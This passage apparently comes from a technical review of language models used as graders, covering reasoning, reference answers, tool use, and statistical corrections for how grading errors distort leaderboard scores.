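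Three human annotators declared a tie in 18% of cases and chose the right answer in 77% of the rest. If a tie counts as half right, they scored about 72%, below both versions of the fact-checking grader. The annotators were non-experts, as in the SAFE study, so this result has the same weakness.

Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and a tool for running code, but without the steps for splitting and checking, its choices didn't improve noticeably on any test. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

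Running code helped more than searching. On competition programming problems, the ArenaHard grader chose the correct program only 38% of the time, worse than guessing, but 72% of the time when it could run the programs. Running a program gives the grader information it can't easily get by reading the code. On other kinds of request, the tools reduced accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, partly because the system sometimes used the wrong tool. For example, it might pick the more accurate of two answers to a dangerous request when the better answer was a refusal.

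### When reasoning improves a grader

Two recent comparisons seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps graders. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The models chose the better answer in each pair from RewardBench, a widely used test of graders. The table shows accuracy for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. In the last column, reasoning was off and the model was given a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

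| Type of request | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 70.3% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Computation, relative to reasoning off | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Reasoning added one point on easy chat, 19 on hard chat, and 19 on mathematics and code. The reference, which nobody had checked, gave more than half the average gain that reasoning did. The researchers didn't test the two together, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps a grader that already has a reference. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored below 50% on hard chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

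Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the missing combination in October 2026, with much stronger models. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, graded 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Every grader had the verified answers. The graders were right 96.5% of the time at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort, a difference of 21 mistakes in 18,000 verdicts.

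The labels in this test overstate the graders' accuracy. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct, so they would have counted a mistake shared by nearly all graders as correct. They labelled the other 47 answers by hand. Accuracy on those was much lower, but effort still made almost no difference (64.2% at the default setting and 64.5% at low effort).

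These two results are compatible. The exam questions were hard, but comparing an answer with the verified one was mostly easy, whereas the Qwen models had to work out which answer was better. The studies also varied different things. A model set to low effort still reasons, and GPT-5.5 got most of its benefit on HalluWorld's command records from the lowest setting. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's result supports using low effort to save money when a reference answer is available, but it is little evidence about the effect of turning reasoning off.

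Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also used RewardBench but found that chain-of-thought prompting often hurt performance. Their graders scored answers from 1 to 9. The usual method keeps only the most likely score, which discards the information in the probabilities of the other scores. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2.

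A brief explanation before the score removed much of this information. The average spread of GPT-4o's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it explained itself first. Reasoning distorts P(True) in much the same way. Across four graders that scored answers one at a time, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when the researchers used the average score, but by only 1.4 points when they used the most likely score.

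Whether graders scored answers separately or chose between two explains part of the conflict. On RewardBench's mathematics and code requests, giving an explanation lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored answers separately, but raised it from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between two. Jayarao and colleagues' graders also chose between two. Difficulty doesn't explain the conflict, since both studies included these requests. A small model seems to need the explanation to compare two long answers, and that benefit outweighs the loss of spread in its judgments. GPT-4o chose about equally well with or without an explanation (93.0% and 93.6%). Training may matter as well, because Qwen3 had learned to reason at length, while Wang and colleagues' graders only followed a request for a brief explanation.

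More reasoning helps graders less when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Feng and colleagues had graders compare six answers to each question, all written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Having the grader write a rubric first reduced contradictions between the two orders of presenting the answers by 16%. Like the ArenaHard prompt, this makes the grader work out what a good answer looks like before it compares the candidates. The test measures only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the graders' preferences were correct.

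### How grading errors distort a leaderboard

Collot and colleagues' formula for error rates also works for accuracy. If a grader passes a share $s$ of a model's correct answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $p$ will score

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.95 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 69%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 75.5%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 6.5, but the better model still scores higher.

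Suppose the weaker model writes more persuasively, so that 45% of its wrong answers pass. It then scores 75%, half a point behind the stronger model. If slightly more than 46% of its wrong answers passed, it would outscore the stronger model. This is a realistic worry, because Tu and colleagues found that strong graders' false-pass rates can rise steeply when they read a persuasive model's reasoning, and other studies found that some graders favour their own answers.

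In practice, graders' mistakes can shift scores by very different amounts. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, the published error counts imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash would have raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by almost 6 points, while the open model gpt-oss 120b would have lowered it by 0.3. This gap is larger than their accuracies, 94.1% and 97.9%, would suggest, because 97% of Flash's mistakes were wrong answers that it passed. gpt-oss passed wrong answers about as often as it rejected correct ones, so its mistakes largely cancelled out. The two Gemini models come from the same company, which may have contributed to Flash's leniency.

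The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts because most design choices made little difference to how well the graders did. Average accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the most detailed one, a difference that was not statistically significant. But by the same calculation, the short prompt inflated the score by about 2 points on average and the detailed prompt by only 0.2, so the detailed prompt looks like the better choice for a leaderboard.

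A strict grader, by contrast, makes scores too low. The legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* passed 85% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. It would have scored GPT-4o at 62%, while the human raters put the model's accuracy at 72%.

If people label a sample of the answers, a researcher can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

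For the stronger model, (0.755 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) gives the correct accuracy, 0.70. Both rates must be measured on answers from the model being evaluated. Applying the general false-pass rate of 30% to the persuasive model would give an accuracy of 69% instead of 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates and lets them vary between kinds of output.

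If the human sample is random, a simpler correction also works. With $h_i$ for the human verdict on answer $i$ and $g_i$ for the grader's (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and $n$ answers in the sample,

$$\hat{p} = q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - g_i)$$

With 400 human labels for the stronger model and a very large number of grader verdicts, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The 400 labels alone would give a margin of 4.5 points, and it would take about 690 labels to match the corrected score. The grader therefore saves about 290 labels, or 42%, which is useful but far from replacing people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a general bound that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. This is usually the situation when testing a new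 model, which may be better than any available grader.

### Choosing a grader and paying for it

For questions with one right answer, money is better spent on verified reference answers than on a stronger grader. When given verified answers, gpt-oss 120b was the most accurate of the ten graders Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested, ahead of GPT-5.5, and low reasoning effort was enough. References mainly require human time. Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write each new finance question and its reference, but checking a model's answer should take less.

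Without reference answers, reasoning is worth the extra computation when a small model has to choose between answers that are hard to tell apart. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, it took less than twice the computation of judging without reasoning, though it would have been mostly wasted on the easy chat requests. If the grader scores answers one at a time and the developer can read its token probabilities, a score given without reasoning and averaged over those probabilities takes less computation and is often better.

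Asking the grader to write its own answer first requires generating one more answer. This is a good choice for familiar subjects, but not for questions the grader gets wrong. Repeated sampling can flag some of those questions, which the developer can then send to search or to a person.

Searching for every fact is the most resource-intensive option. If two answers contain 20 facts each and the grader makes up to three searches per fact, the default limit in Findeis and colleagues' tool, one comparison can take 120 searches. At that rate, each of the two extra correct choices per hundred pairs over the ArenaHard prompt would take up to 6,000 searches. Search makes more sense for recent or obscure subjects. The grader doesn't need to read all of a source the system finds. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of the grader's recall, while adding ten irrelevant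 documents to the source lowered performance by 2 to 5 points.

Combining several graders can help, but the benefit is limited. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the tone of sentences, averaging three different models reduced bias by about a third, because some models tended to rate too high and others too low. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the models share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the best single grader and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This comparison favours the single grader, because the researchers chose it by its results on the same items.

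Feeding a grader's criticism back to the model calls for even more caution, because it can make the model's answers worse. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a model initially followed 84% of the instructions it was given, as checked by a program. It followed 70% after feedback from a grader that couldn't see the instructions, and 87% when the researchers told it to revise without any feedback.

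However the grader is set up, a leaderboard needs human labels for each model on it, both for answers the grader passed and for those it failed. Graduate-level annotators in Feng and colleagues' study took 7 to 10 minutes to compare two answers, so 400 comparisons would take roughly 50 to 70 hours. When two corrected scores differ by less than their margin of error, running the grader on more answers will hardly help, so the developer has to collect more human labels or report a tie.
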